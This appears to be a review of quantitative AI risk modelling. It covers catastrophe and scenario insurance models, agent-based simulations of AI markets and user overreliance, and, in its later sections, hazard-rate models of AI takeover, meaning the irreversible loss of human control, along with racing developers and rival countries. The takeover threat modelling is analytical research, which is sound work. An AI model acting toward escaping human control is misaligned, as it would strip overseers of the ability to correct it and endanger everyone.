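An aggregate model adds up the costs $Z_i$ of the $N(t)$ events that occur up to time $t$, where $N(t)$ is usually a Poisson variable. It works well for car accidents, which are numerous and mostly independent. It can include accumulation if an event is defined as the whole hurricane or faulty update instead of one customer's claim, but the distribution of $Z$ is then hard to estimate when no such event is on record.

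For natural disasters, insurers use catastrophe models that build up this distribution event by event. Modellers create thousands of artificial storms or earthquakes, give each an annual probability, look up which insured buildings lie in its path, and estimate the damage to each. An AI version would replace the map with a list of which customers depend on which models and software. Here is an invented example for an insurer with 10,000 customers:

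| Event | Annual probability | Customers exposed | Share with a claim | Average claim | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad update from developer A | 1 in 50 | 6,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $60 million |
| Bad update from developer B | 1 in 50 | 3,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $30 million |
| Malicious code in a package that both use | 1 in 200 | 9,000 | 20% | $500,000 | $900 million |

The expected loss is $6.3 million a year, of which $4.5 million comes from the event in the last row. Ten years of claims would have a 95% chance of containing no such event.

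The same table gives the risk for one customer. A company that depends on developer A has about a 0.2% chance of a claim each year, half from a bad update and half from the malicious code. A company that uses neither developer has no risk from these events, although it is also one of the 10,000 customers. Catastrophe models are therefore hybrids that use a short list of common events for the whole portfolio but follow each customer's exposure separately.

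There is little AI claims history for filling in such a table. Nagaraj and Lee note that a company may have had one fleet-wide event or none, so the most important parameter is the hardest to estimate. Past losses are also a poor guide when developers keep replacing their models and attackers look for whatever the current defences miss, whereas a hurricane's path doesn't depend on where the sea walls are.

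Insured losses also understate harm. If each policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer in the example can't lose more than $10 billion in a year in which every customer makes one claim, but the damage has no such limit. A payment also can't undo the leak of a medical database. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that irreversible harm from AI agents has no equivalent of a bank's capital, which absorbs financial losses.

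### Scenarios first, probabilities second

Nobody can give a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, which arises before any estimate can be made. The list of possible harms from advanced AI is incomplete. With a new drug, by contrast, doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and what it costs.

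They use terrorism insurance as a model for filling it in. A US government programme sends insurers detailed descriptions of hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres north-east. Insurers have to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The scenario is detailed enough for them to look up which of their customers are inside the contaminated area.

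Carpenter and colleagues propose to do this regularly for AI:

1. One team writes detailed scenarios, including what causes the disaster and what might limit it.
2. Underwriters, the people at insurance companies who decide which risks to cover and at what price, estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the teams start again with new or revised scenarios.

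They want the scenario writers to be independent of the underwriters, which makes sense because writers may become attached to scenarios they invented.

A jump process combines the estimates. Losses stay at zero until an event occurs and then jump by a random amount. If the underwriters give scenario $j$ an annual rate $\lambda_j$ and a distribution of losses $G_j$, and the scenarios occur independently, then the total rate of events and the distribution of the loss from each event are

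$$\Lambda = \sum_j \lambda_j, \qquad G = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\Lambda}\,G_j$$

The frequency and severity model needs these two inputs. In the example of the insurer with 10,000 customers, leaving out the malicious code scenario would give an expected loss of $1.8 million a year and a worst event of $60 million. Including it raises these to $6.3 million and $900 million. Events nobody has imagined still count as zero, so the result is a lower bound even with perfect underwriting.

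The mathematics shows that, under certain assumptions, the method beats relying on history alone. It doesn't show that underwriters can estimate the probabilities, and they have no claims to check their estimates against. Detail makes estimation harder because the probability of that exact bomb at that exact corner is practically zero. An underwriter therefore has to price the whole class of attacks it represents, and two underwriters may define that class differently. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. Carpenter and colleagues expect detail to restrain exaggerated fears, because a scenario that needs six unlikely steps looks less likely once they are all written down. Both effects are plausible, and an experiment with underwriters could show which is stronger.

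Adding the rates also requires that no event appears under two scenarios and that one event doesn't make another more likely. Cyberattacks often violate the second condition because attackers copy methods that work. Nagaraj and Lee therefore model this contagion with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events.

### Borrowed loss distributions

Even with a good list of scenarios, someone has to choose the distribution of losses for each. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing one from a similar process that people have studied for longer. When an AI-driven robot replaces an older one in a warehouse, the modeller starts with the older robot's record and adds a small chance of something much worse:

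$$T_{\text{AI}} = \begin{cases} \tilde T & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ Z & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

$\tilde T$ follows the borrowed distribution and $Z$ follows a heavy-tailed one. Experts choose $\varepsilon$ and the tail heaviness $\xi$, and the modeller revises both as data from the AI system arrive.

This is a sensible way to model ordinary losses, because a few hundred runs will show whether the new robot behaves like the old one. The catastrophic part takes many more runs to estimate. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000, there is a 37% chance of seeing no extreme loss in 1,000 runs. The heaviness of the tail is even harder to estimate. Suppose that extreme losses start at $1 million and exceed $z$ million with probability $z^{-1/\xi}$. With $\xi = 0.5$, the median extreme loss is $1.4 million and one in 10,000 exceeds $100 million. With $\xi = 1$,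 the median is $2 million and one in 100 exceeds $100 million. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from a handful of extreme losses, yet an extreme loss is 100 times as likely to exceed $100 million in the second. At $\xi = 1$ the average loss is also infinite, so an insurer could not set a price without capping its payouts.

A distribution borrowed from older robots is even less useful for estimating accumulated losses. Those robots break down one at a time, from wear and local accidents, so their failure records include no case of one update stopping a thousand robots at once.

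Perrier recommends linking the separate distributions with copulas, functions that let a modeller choose how closely losses move together without changing the distribution of each loss. The shared factor in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation is an example, called a Gaussian copula. It models rare disasters poorly because any two agents come closer to failing independently as the failures become more extreme. Perrier also lists the t-copula, which keeps extreme losses linked. Both may fit moderate losses about equally well, so choosing between them again requires judgement. Making that choice explicitly is still better than leaving dependence out. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review that Perrier co-wrote, describes this omission as a common fault of published attempts to quantify AI risk.

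## Simulated societies of developers, users and regulators

People react to incidents: users leave, regulators investigate, and developers spend more on safety. An insurer's table of events treats behaviour as fixed, but an agent-based model can include these reactions, so one simulated incident can change the chance of the next. Between January 2025 and October 2026, researchers published four simulations that try this for AI, two of which use language models to play companies or officials.

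### One month in a simulated AI market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates 40 months of an AI market. The market has six developers with fictional names, an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores, a news outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. In the main runs, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while the other participants follow fixed rules. A second set of runs uses fixed rules for every participant.

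Each month has four stages:

1. Each developer reads about its scores, market share and recent incidents, then divides its budget among research, safety and product.
2. The evaluator tests the developers' models and publishes the scores, and developers revise their beliefs about what each benchmark rewards.
3. The simulation draws incidents at random, and the news outlet reports on them.
4. Consumers decide whether to switch, the regulator whether to intervene, and the funders whom to back. Funding and penalties reach the developers the following month.

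A developer's chance of an incident in a given month is

$$p = 0.20\,(1-1.5\,s)\,(0.3+1.5\,m)\,\sqrt{M} + h$$

where $s$ is the share of its budget that goes to safety, $m$ its market share, and $M$ the size of the whole market relative to the start. The last term, $h$, adds 0.02 for each major or critical incident in the past 15 months, up to 0.10. A sanction cuts the chance by a quarter, and the simulation keeps $p$ between 2% and 50%.

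In the first month, a developer that has 40% of the market and spends 20% of its budget on safety has a 12.6% chance of an incident. Since 7% of incidents are critical, the highest of four grades, its chance of a critical one is about 0.9%. If it has a critical incident, its users' satisfaction falls by 0.23 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and this effect halves about every two months. If its market share then drops to 10% and it raises safety spending to 30%, the simulation uses a safety share of only 23%, because it averages budgets over three months. The developer's chance of another incident the next month falls to about 8%, mainly because it has fewer users.

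Those users have gone to its competitors, whose risk rises. If all six developers spend 20% on safety, the formula gives an expected 0.46 incidents in the first month regardless of how users are distributed, because market shares always add up to one. A one-line aggregate calculation would give the same total, but the agent-level model is needed to show which developer has the incident and how everyone reacts.

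The regulator can ask for voluntary commitments, publish warnings, require disclosure, order audits or impose penalties. Its thresholds for a low, medium and high response are incident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. If it calculates the rate from the ten months of incidents it sees, one incident crosses the lowest threshold, two cross the middle one and three cross the highest. A developer with a constant 12.6% monthly risk would have three or more incidents in about 12% of ten-month periods by chance. Dave and colleagues used the same thresholds in every run, so their results don't show whether a quicker regulator would prevent incidents. They also assumed that sanctions reduce incidents by a quarter.

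The experiment varied whether benchmarks publish their contents or keep them private. Private benchmarks are supposed to be harder for developers to train for. Making every benchmark private brought scores closer to user satisfaction on ten of the 13 benchmarks but moved them further from it on the other three.

The results on the timing of incidents bear more directly on risk. Across 50 runs, the final market share of one developer, Orion Labs, ranged from 7% to 81%. It ended with 7% to 44% in the five runs where it had a critical incident in month 7, and with 32% to 73% in the eight runs where its first critical incident came in month 20 or later. The 50 runs are weaker evidence than 50 independent runs would be, because runs with the same random seed begin with the same incidents. There were only ten incident histories, and all five runs with the early incident share one.

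### Users who stop checking

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who each face 100 tasks. For each task, a user can work alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check the answer. Harm arises when a user accepts a wrong answer, though the model has no incidents as such. Users who check an answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it unchecked overestimate its quality. Users also copy their neighbours, so the appeal of accepting an answer unchecked rises by $s$ times the share of neighbours who have just done so.

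With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising $s$ from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of decisions in which users checked the AI's answer from 29% to 0.2%. Over-reliance, which weights unchecked answers by how wrong they were, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. It made no difference whether the network had a few highly connected hubs or random links.

Biswas also analyses a mean-field version, in which the share of users who don't check, $u$, solves

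$$u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(su-c)}}$$

Here $c$ is the advantage of being careful and $\theta$ measures how consistently people choose the better option. With $\theta = 10$, $s = 0.6$ and $c = 0.3$, the aggregate equation has two stable solutions, at 7% and 93%, so a small push could tip a population from mostly careful to mostly careless. The agent-based simulation never tipped. Populations that started with low and high trust ended up in the same state, and checking declined smoothly as $s$ rose. Biswas attributes the difference to variation between users, chance, and changes in $c$ as users learn.

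Biswas compared three remedies at $s = 0.3$, where only 4% of decisions involved checking. Letting users see when their neighbours checked raised this to 100%. Weakening the influence of careless neighbours by 40% raised it to 17%, and cutting the cost of checking by three quarters raised it to 12%. Biswas concludes that changing what users see others do works better than reducing the cost of checking. But the comparison is uneven, because visible checking was given an influence of 1.0, more than three times that of the careless behaviour it opposed. When its influence was weaker, visible checking restored checking only partly.

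### Insurance for 300 firms

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulate 300 firms that choose whether to buy AI services from four vendors and whether to insure against the resulting losses. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, makes the firms' decisions and conducts their negotiations. The incidents are partly real because they come from an AI agent that carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in sealed workspaces. A program checked the agent's work for failures and violations, and fixed rules turned these into financial losses.

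Yuan and colleagues ran the 300-day simulation three times with insurance and three times without, using the same firms and the same AI failures in each pair. Final AI adoption averaged 75% without insurance and 84% with it. Over the three runs, 13 firms went bankrupt without insurance and 4 with it, so a firm's risk of bankruptcy fell from 1.4% to 0.4%.

However, total harm probably rose. Uncompensated losses fell from \$4.64 million to \$3.08 million, but insurers paid out \$4.70 million. If the \$3.08 million is what remained after those payments, losses before compensation rose by about two thirds, to \$7.8 million, because more firms were using AI for longer. The real increase could be larger, because Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant, so the simulated firms did not become more careless once insured. An insurer that looked only at bankruptcies would miss that its policies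 had increased the number of incidents.

### A regulator with too many reports

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a regulator that can handle only half of the work it receives. It models individual reports of AI risks rather than people, so it is the least agent-based of the four models. The regulator receives an average of 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. The simulation draws each report's potential damage from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, so a few reports account for much of the total potential damage.

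Cebrian and colleagues compared four ways for a regulator to choose which reports to handle, with 100 runs of each. The average potential damage of the handled reports was 559 when the regulator gave priority to serious reports and 458 when it also aimed for variety. It was 205 when the regulator chose at random and 181 when it took reports in order of arrival. The higher averages under the two priority-based methods are almost guaranteed by the design, because the priority score depends on the damage.

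The feedback is more interesting. Each source has an incentive to report, $I$, which changes according to

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + \gamma\,(\pi_t - \beta)\,I_t$$

where $\pi_t$ is the share of its reports that the regulator handles, $\beta$ the share it expects, and $\gamma$ the speed of adjustment. When the regulator favoured serious reports, experts' incentive rose and ordinary users' fell. Problems that mostly users report, such as poor content moderation, then became more common again. A regulator that watched only the number of user reports could mistake this silence for safety.

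The priority score also gives catastrophes relatively little extra weight, because it is the logarithm of one plus the damage times the ease of encountering the problem. An expert report of a problem with potential damage of 1,000,000 might score 12.6, while a typical user report scores 3.6. The expert report takes about as much work as five user reports, which together score 18. Maximising the total score, as the published formula does, would therefore mean choosing the five minor problems over the catastrophe. The code may behave better, since in the published runs this policy favoured reports that take more work.

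### Four kinds of check

Modellers usually begin by documenting their rules in enough detail for others to rebuild the model. Many follow a standard format called ODD, for "overview, design concepts and details". Modellers then check whether the model reproduces several known patterns at once, since many different sets of rules can reproduce a single pattern. Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions most affect the result. The hardest test is to predict data that the modeller did not use to build the model.

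| | Documented rules | Known patterns | Sensitivity analysis | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave and colleagues | Code, prompts and parameters | Three built in; two emerged, with no outside data to compare | Varied benchmarks, language models and some rules | No |
| Biswas | Extended ODD format; code promised | Three, one of them the main result | Systematic | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Code and parameters | Adoption by sector and firm size, among others | Yes, plus a rule-based comparison | No |
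| Cebrian and colleagues | Code and equations | Heavy-tailed damage, as an input | Repeated the runs | No; applied the rules to real chats |

Some of these checks were almost certain to pass. Yuan and colleagues confirmed that firms saw only three of the four vendors at a time, but the program never shows them more than three. Their finding that digital firms adopted AI about ten rounds earlier than others is more informative because it agrees with the direction of European statistics. Biswas's third pattern, the collapse in checking, is the result the model is supposed to explain. The other two are that users lose trust when they see a poor AI's errors, which was a small effect (0.497 against 0.534), and that they gain trust in a good AI.

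For the sensitivity analysis, Biswas used the Morris method, which changes one parameter at a time from many starting points and averages the size of the effect:

$$\mu^*_i = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\left|\frac{y(x_k+\Delta e_i)-y(x_k)}{\Delta}\right|$$

Here $y$ is the output, $x_k$ one of $r$ starting points, and $\Delta e_i$ a step in parameter $i$ alone. Task difficulty had the largest effect on over-reliance (0.29), followed by AI quality (0.12). When tasks were hard and the AI was poor, the effort of checking mattered most. This is hard to reconcile with making checking easier being the weakest remedy, and it suggests that the ranking of remedies depends on how strong Biswas made each one.

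Cebrian and colleagues applied their rules to 152,296 toxic ChatGPT conversations, which they describe as validation. They set the damage of each conversation to an automated toxicity score times 500, so it could not exceed 500. The exercise shows that the rules can sort real records, but it does not test the heavy tail of damage or show whether the sorting prevented any harm.

Dave and colleagues explain that they can't test predictions about alternative policies, because nobody can observe the real market under a policy it didn't have. A modeller could still run a partial test by setting the rules using incidents up to 2025 and then predicting how customers and regulators reacted to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

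### Language models as simulated people

Language models are attractive for simulating companies and officials because they can read a news report and respond in ways that no programmer wrote down. The danger is that the simulated people will all think alike. Dave and colleagues cite a review by Wu and others (2026) in which most studies found less variety among language-model agents than among people. They also cite another review warning that such agents drift towards an "average persona".

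Too little variety among the simulated agents could distort the tail of the total in either direction. It removes the reckless firm or stubborn official who sets off a disaster, making extreme outcomes too rare. But if one model plays every agent, they may all panic at the same news, which makes extreme outcomes too common. In Yuan and colleagues' simulation, Qwen3-8B plays all 300 firms, so any bias it has affects every firm, and repeating the simulation with new random seeds doesn't average it out. When these firms compared insurance quotes, they chose 51% of those priced at or below the median and only 3% of those above it. Real firms may be less sensitive to price.

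The choice of model also affects how often the simulated developers mention incidents. In Dave and colleagues' market, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned incidents in about 62% of its planning notes when it played the developers, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21% for GPT-5.5. These are keyword counts, and GPT-5.5's notes appear to be shorter, so the developers' concern about incidents may differ less than the counts suggest. All three models gave similar results on private benchmarks, and fixed rules agreed with Sonnet on the direction of change for 12 of 13. However, those results depend mostly on the scoring rules, which were the same in every version.

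Reactions to a shock were less stable, although these are the most important reactions to get right in a model of catastrophes. Dave and colleagues told the simulated companies that an open-source rival had nearly caught up at a tenth of the training cost. In one run, four of the five other developers raised the share of their budgets spent on research by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three further runs, changes ranged from a cut of 8 points to a rise of 4, with no consistent direction. Dave and colleagues drew no conclusion about how developers would respond.

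### Extremes that come from the rules

Supporters often claim that agent-based models capture extremes that aggregate models miss. Their argument rests on emergent behaviour. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, for example, an early incident leaves Orion Labs with 7% of the market, although no rule specifies that result.

The size of such an effect still depends on numbers that Dave and colleagues chose. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a month because of a critical incident. The size of that loss depends on how strongly users react to incidents, which they set by hand after looking at cases such as Boeing's 737 MAX. They also fixed the share of incidents in each grade of severity, so the simulation can't produce anything worse than "critical", however the developers behave.

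Cebrian and colleagues' model allows much larger disasters but assumes how often they occur. For expert reports, the chance that damage exceeds a large value $d$ is roughly $(d/500)^{-1.5}$, so about one report in 90,000 exceeds 1,000,000. If the exponent were −2, about one in 4 million would, so the result is as sensitive to the tail as it was for Perrier's loss distributions. Cebrian and colleagues cite a work on data compression for the exponent, apparently by mistake.

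Even when a simulation's rules are right, estimating rare outcomes takes many runs. Estimating a 1% probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 10,000. Each run of Dave and colleagues' market with Sonnet takes about an hour, so 10,000 runs in sequence would take more than a year. Agents that follow fixed rules need no language model, which makes many more runs practical, but the modeller has to specify how they react.

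Defenders reply that this criticism misunderstands the models' purpose. Dave and colleagues use their simulation to generate hypotheses, Biswas wants to isolate mechanisms and find the direction of effects, and neither claims to forecast. On this view, a model can get the incident rate wrong and still correctly show which of two policies is better, because the error affects both.

This defence is good for using the models to explore mechanisms but weaker for using them to compare policies, because a mistake about how one policy works affects only one side of the comparison. Yuan and colleagues' insurance looks better because insured firms stay careful in the model, as does Biswas's visible checking because it had the strongest setting. Accepting the defence also means giving up any claim to estimate the probability of a catastrophic year.

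Hypotheses from these models are most useful when testing them takes few resources. Biswas suggests an experiment that changes what users see of one another's behaviour. For instance, a company could show some teams how often colleagues check AI answers and show other teams how often colleagues accept them unchecked. If the model is right, the first group should start checking more and the second less.

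## Hazard-rate models of AI takeover

No incident database, mileage record or claims history contains an AI takeover, an event in which humans irreversibly lose control over AI systems, so any comparison of policies against it has to start from judgement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a single judgement-based hazard rate for the whole world, and two companion preprints by the same economist add competing companies and a rival country. A takeover would affect everybody at once, so one person's risk is about the same as the world's.

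### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

The model covers a "takeoff period". It begins when an AI system can fully automate software engineering and ends when one outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, $F$, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. A company divides its computing power, $K$, among capability research, safety research and customers, and $K$ doubles every six months. Capability grows at the rate

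$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \theta\,e^{\rho F}\sqrt{xK}$$

where $x$ is the share of computing power that goes to capability research and $\theta$ sets the overall speed. The factor $e^{\rho F}$ grows tenfold over the period, because better AI speeds up AI research. The square root means that four times as much computing power only doubles the speed.

Safety knowledge, $S$, starts at zero and grows at the rate

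$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the share that goes to safety research. At the usual share of 5% the bracket equals 1, and $S$ grows by $\sigma = 0.086$ a month. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power. The other half has diminishing returns, so a company that put everything into safety would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

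The hazard rate combines the two:

$$\lambda(t) = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The state hazard, $h(F)$, is the danger per month of operating systems of capability $F$. The step hazard, $k(F)$ per unit of capability gained, comes from advancing to stronger systems that nobody yet understands, so its monthly rate depends on the speed of progress. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to $S$ halves them. As with any hazard rate, the probability of a takeover by the end of the period, $T$, is $1 - e^{-H}$, where $H = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt$ is the cumulative hazard.

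At full speed, with half of all computing power in capability research, the period lasts 18 months and $\lambda$ climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 per month. $\lambda$ can exceed 1 because it is a rate rather than a probability. If it stayed at 1.20 for a whole month, the probability of a takeover in that month would be $1 - e^{-1.2}$, or 70%. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard $H$ falls in the last three months.

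### Early and late pauses

A year of safety research at the usual share adds 1.03 to $S$, which multiplies all later hazard by $e^{-1.03}$, about 0.36. Suppose a company stops capability research for the first year, continues safety research, and then follows its original path. The step hazard is zero during the pause because capability doesn't advance. The state hazard continues, but it starts at only 0.00235 a month and shrinks as knowledge grows.

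| | No pause | One-year pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard while waiting | 0 | 0.018 |
| Cumulative hazard while advancing | 1.386 | 0.493 |
| Total | 1.386 | 0.511 |
| Probability of takeover | 75% | 40% |

The same pause at month 17 would be a disaster. By then the state hazard is about 0.18 a month, and only 0.66 of the cumulative hazard is still ahead. Waiting a year adds 1.37 to the total and saves 0.43, so the probability rises from 75% to about 90%. More generally, an extra month of waiting at the usual safety share reduces risk if

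$$\sigma A(t) > h(F)\,e^{-S}$$

where $A(t)$ is the cumulative hazard still ahead. On the full-speed path this stops being true at month 15.9.

Slowing down similarly adds state hazard, because it spreads the same advance over more months. It leaves the step hazard unchanged, apart from the effect of extra safety knowledge. If safety research achieved nothing, cutting capability research from 50% to 7.7% of computing power would raise the probability of a takeover by 5.4 percentage points.

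### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in a worked example of how governments might slow AI development. Gan scaled $h$ and $k$ until the full-speed path gave a cumulative hazard of $-\ln(1-0.75) = 1.386$. Someone who believed the probability was 25% could scale them to give a cumulative hazard of 0.288 instead, and the model would return 25%. The model therefore provides no evidence about how likely a takeover is.

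The factor of 0.36 is also partly a judgement. The AI Futures Project estimated that a government cap on each company's risk, with outside assessors, would lower the probability to about 40%. Gan modelled that policy as the one-year pause in the table and chose $\sigma$ to give 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The equal split between state and step hazard on the full-speed path is also an assumption.

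With these inputs fixed, researchers can use the model to compare different paths and policies, which they can't do with an estimate of 75% alone. The comparisons' usefulness depends on whether they hold under different inputs.

### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

Could a regulator promise both to keep the hazard rate below a ceiling and to delay each level of capability by at most a year? A year is the estimated time a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

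Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Without safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge, $S$, must reach at least $\ln 57 \approx 4.05$. Even with all computing power in safety research, $S$ grows by only 0.236 a month and takes 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline to reach that level. Meeting both the ceiling and the deadline is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the calibration assumes.

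One plan that can work is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then repeat the full-speed path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so an eighth of it can do the research that originally took half, and the rest can go to safety. This plan satisfies both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the probability of a takeover is 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. It is not known whether any plan works when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level.

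These limits don't change when Gan reruns the model with a full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion to the hazard. If a law set the ceiling as a fixed number, the limits would depend on the level of risk. With the ceiling kept at 0.0492, for example, a full-speed risk of 25% would reduce the final hazard from 57 to about 12 times the ceiling, and the lower limit from 0.57 to about 0.35.

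The plan also relies on early safety knowledge staying useful for much stronger systems. If half of that knowledge loses its value as capability rises, the plan fails even at the assumed productivity. Gan compared several rules under ten versions of the safety technology. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research lowered the probability of a takeover in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a risk ceiling ranged from a 74-point decrease to a 24-point increase, because a ceiling delays development late, when waiting is dangerous. The case for early safety research is therefore more robust than the case for a ceiling.

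### Three competing developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, replaces the single company with three that compete for a commercial prize. Each chooses one value of $x$ for the whole period, and each contributes a third of the total hazard. A company that slows down reduces only its own third and may lose the prize. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by all three companies would reduce cumulative hazard by at least

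$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N = 3$ is the number of companies, $r$ = 0.25% is the monthly discount rate, $\pi = 0.5$ is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and $\kappa = 0.075$ measures how strongly an earlier finish improves a company's odds of winning. The result is 8.3% a month. A rule that sets the same $x$ for every company leaves each company's odds of winning unchanged, so the companies would jointly accept delay for a reduction of only $r$ = 0.25%.

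| | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company restrained, two responding | 0.06% and 35% | differs | 57% |
| No prize for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan chose $\kappa$ to make the companies race at 50%, so the first row is an input and the other rows are results. They suggest that voluntary restraint by one company achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, with no other measures, they would also race faster, and the probability would fall only to 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits, won't slow the race because it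 sets no limit on speed.

When the full-speed risk is 25%, the risk under the common rule is 3.8%, still much lower than under racing. But the explanation for the race changes, since removing the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule at the higher full-speed risk and 69% at the lower one. These shares depend on removing the prize before correcting each company's neglect of the hazard it shares with others. Averaged over both orders, they are 65% and 44%. Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8%, no value of $\kappa$ makes the companies race at 50%, so someone who puts that risk at 10% can't use this calibration.

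The 6% figure is the most doubtful. It relies on safety knowledge cutting the hazard about 380-fold over 69 months, which extrapolates a judgement about a one-year delay to almost six years. It also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while companies spend almost none of it on capability research.

### A rival country

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a second country that is six months behind the leader, learns partly from the leader's progress, and produces hazard of its own. Including this follower can reverse a policy's effect. If the follower is ignored, a risk ceiling lowers the probability of a takeover by the leader's systems from 75% to 65%. With the follower racing, the same ceiling raises the global probability of takeover from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down just when its systems are most dangerous and the follower catches up with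 equally dangerous systems.

If both countries pause for two years, the global probability falls to 7%, assuming the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If the danger from the second country lasts until it finishes too, the probability is 79%, so this assumption matters about as much as the pause.

A joint pause also becomes harder to maintain because computing power keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader, but only 5.7 months if it resumed after two years. With invented values for each country's gains and monitoring costs, Gan finds that an agreement can last until month 18.9. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. With the takeover model's own risks instead of the invented ones, an agreement is possible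 only between months 6.1 and 10.4, or barely at all if the full-speed risk is 25%. The shrinking time to respond follows from the equations, but the dates are illustrative. The three preprints share an author and a model, so they don't independently support one another.

### Heavy tails from a threshold

These models treat takeover as an event that either happens or doesn't, so they give no distribution of damage. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives one, using a model that also contains no individuals. In it, a quantity $\alpha$, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system, varies at random. There is no damage until $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha_c$, when the system jumps to a new state and causes damage $Y$.

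The tail of $Y$ depends on how damage changes beyond the threshold. Suppose first that it is greatest just past the threshold, as in $Y = 1/(\alpha - \alpha_c)$. Then

$$\Pr(Y > y) = \Pr\left(\alpha_c < \alpha < \alpha_c + \frac{1}{y}\right) \approx \frac{f(\alpha_c)}{y}$$

where $f(\alpha_c)$ is the probability density of $\alpha$ at the threshold. Damage ten times as large is only about ten times as rare, even if $\alpha$ itself follows a thin-tailed bell curve. If damage instead grows with the distance past the threshold, a bell curve for $\alpha$ produces a thin tail. Here is an example with a standard normal $\alpha$ and a threshold of 2:

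| Chance that damage exceeds | Greatest at the threshold, $Y = 1/(\alpha-2)$ | Growing with distance, $Y = 10(\alpha-2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 0.05% | less than 1 in $10^{32}$ |

Perrier's proof mixes the two cases. It assumes the first, in which damage becomes infinite at the threshold, but then uses a formula from the second, in which damage grows with distance past the threshold. The paper's worked example, a standard model of sudden jumps called a fold, belongs to the second case, where damage has a heavy tail only if $\alpha$ already has one. The first case does refute the idea that aggregate models must have thin tails. However, an AI system would fit that case only if it did more harm when barely past the threshold than when far beyond it, and Perrier has no data showing that any system does.

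### What a single hazard rate leaves out

The hazard equation doesn't include exposure. Suppose a company pauses all research for a year and uses its computing power to serve customers instead. By the end of the year, it would be using about nine times as much computing power to serve them as at the start, yet $h(F)$ would be the same. The equation also doesn't distinguish a system that drafts emails from one that runs a power grid.

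A hazard rate also leaves out chains of events. Its single number could include the chance of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it couldn't show whether closing the agents' message board would have prevented that attack.

The paper with three developers restores competition between companies but treats the companies as identical. They have the same technology, computing power and hazard, and they can't respond to a rival's progress during the takeoff, so one equation is enough to find how fast they race. Treating them as identical also limits the finding about voluntary restraint. If one careless company caused 90% of the hazard, restraining that company alone could achieve most of what a common rule does.

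### The dispute over such numbers

Critics have good reason to distrust a probability for an event with no precedent. Other estimates are far below 75%. Gan cites a forecasting group's 25% for a takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Part of the gap exists because the 75% assumes a full-speed takeoff with little safety effort and the others don't, but a large disagreement remains.

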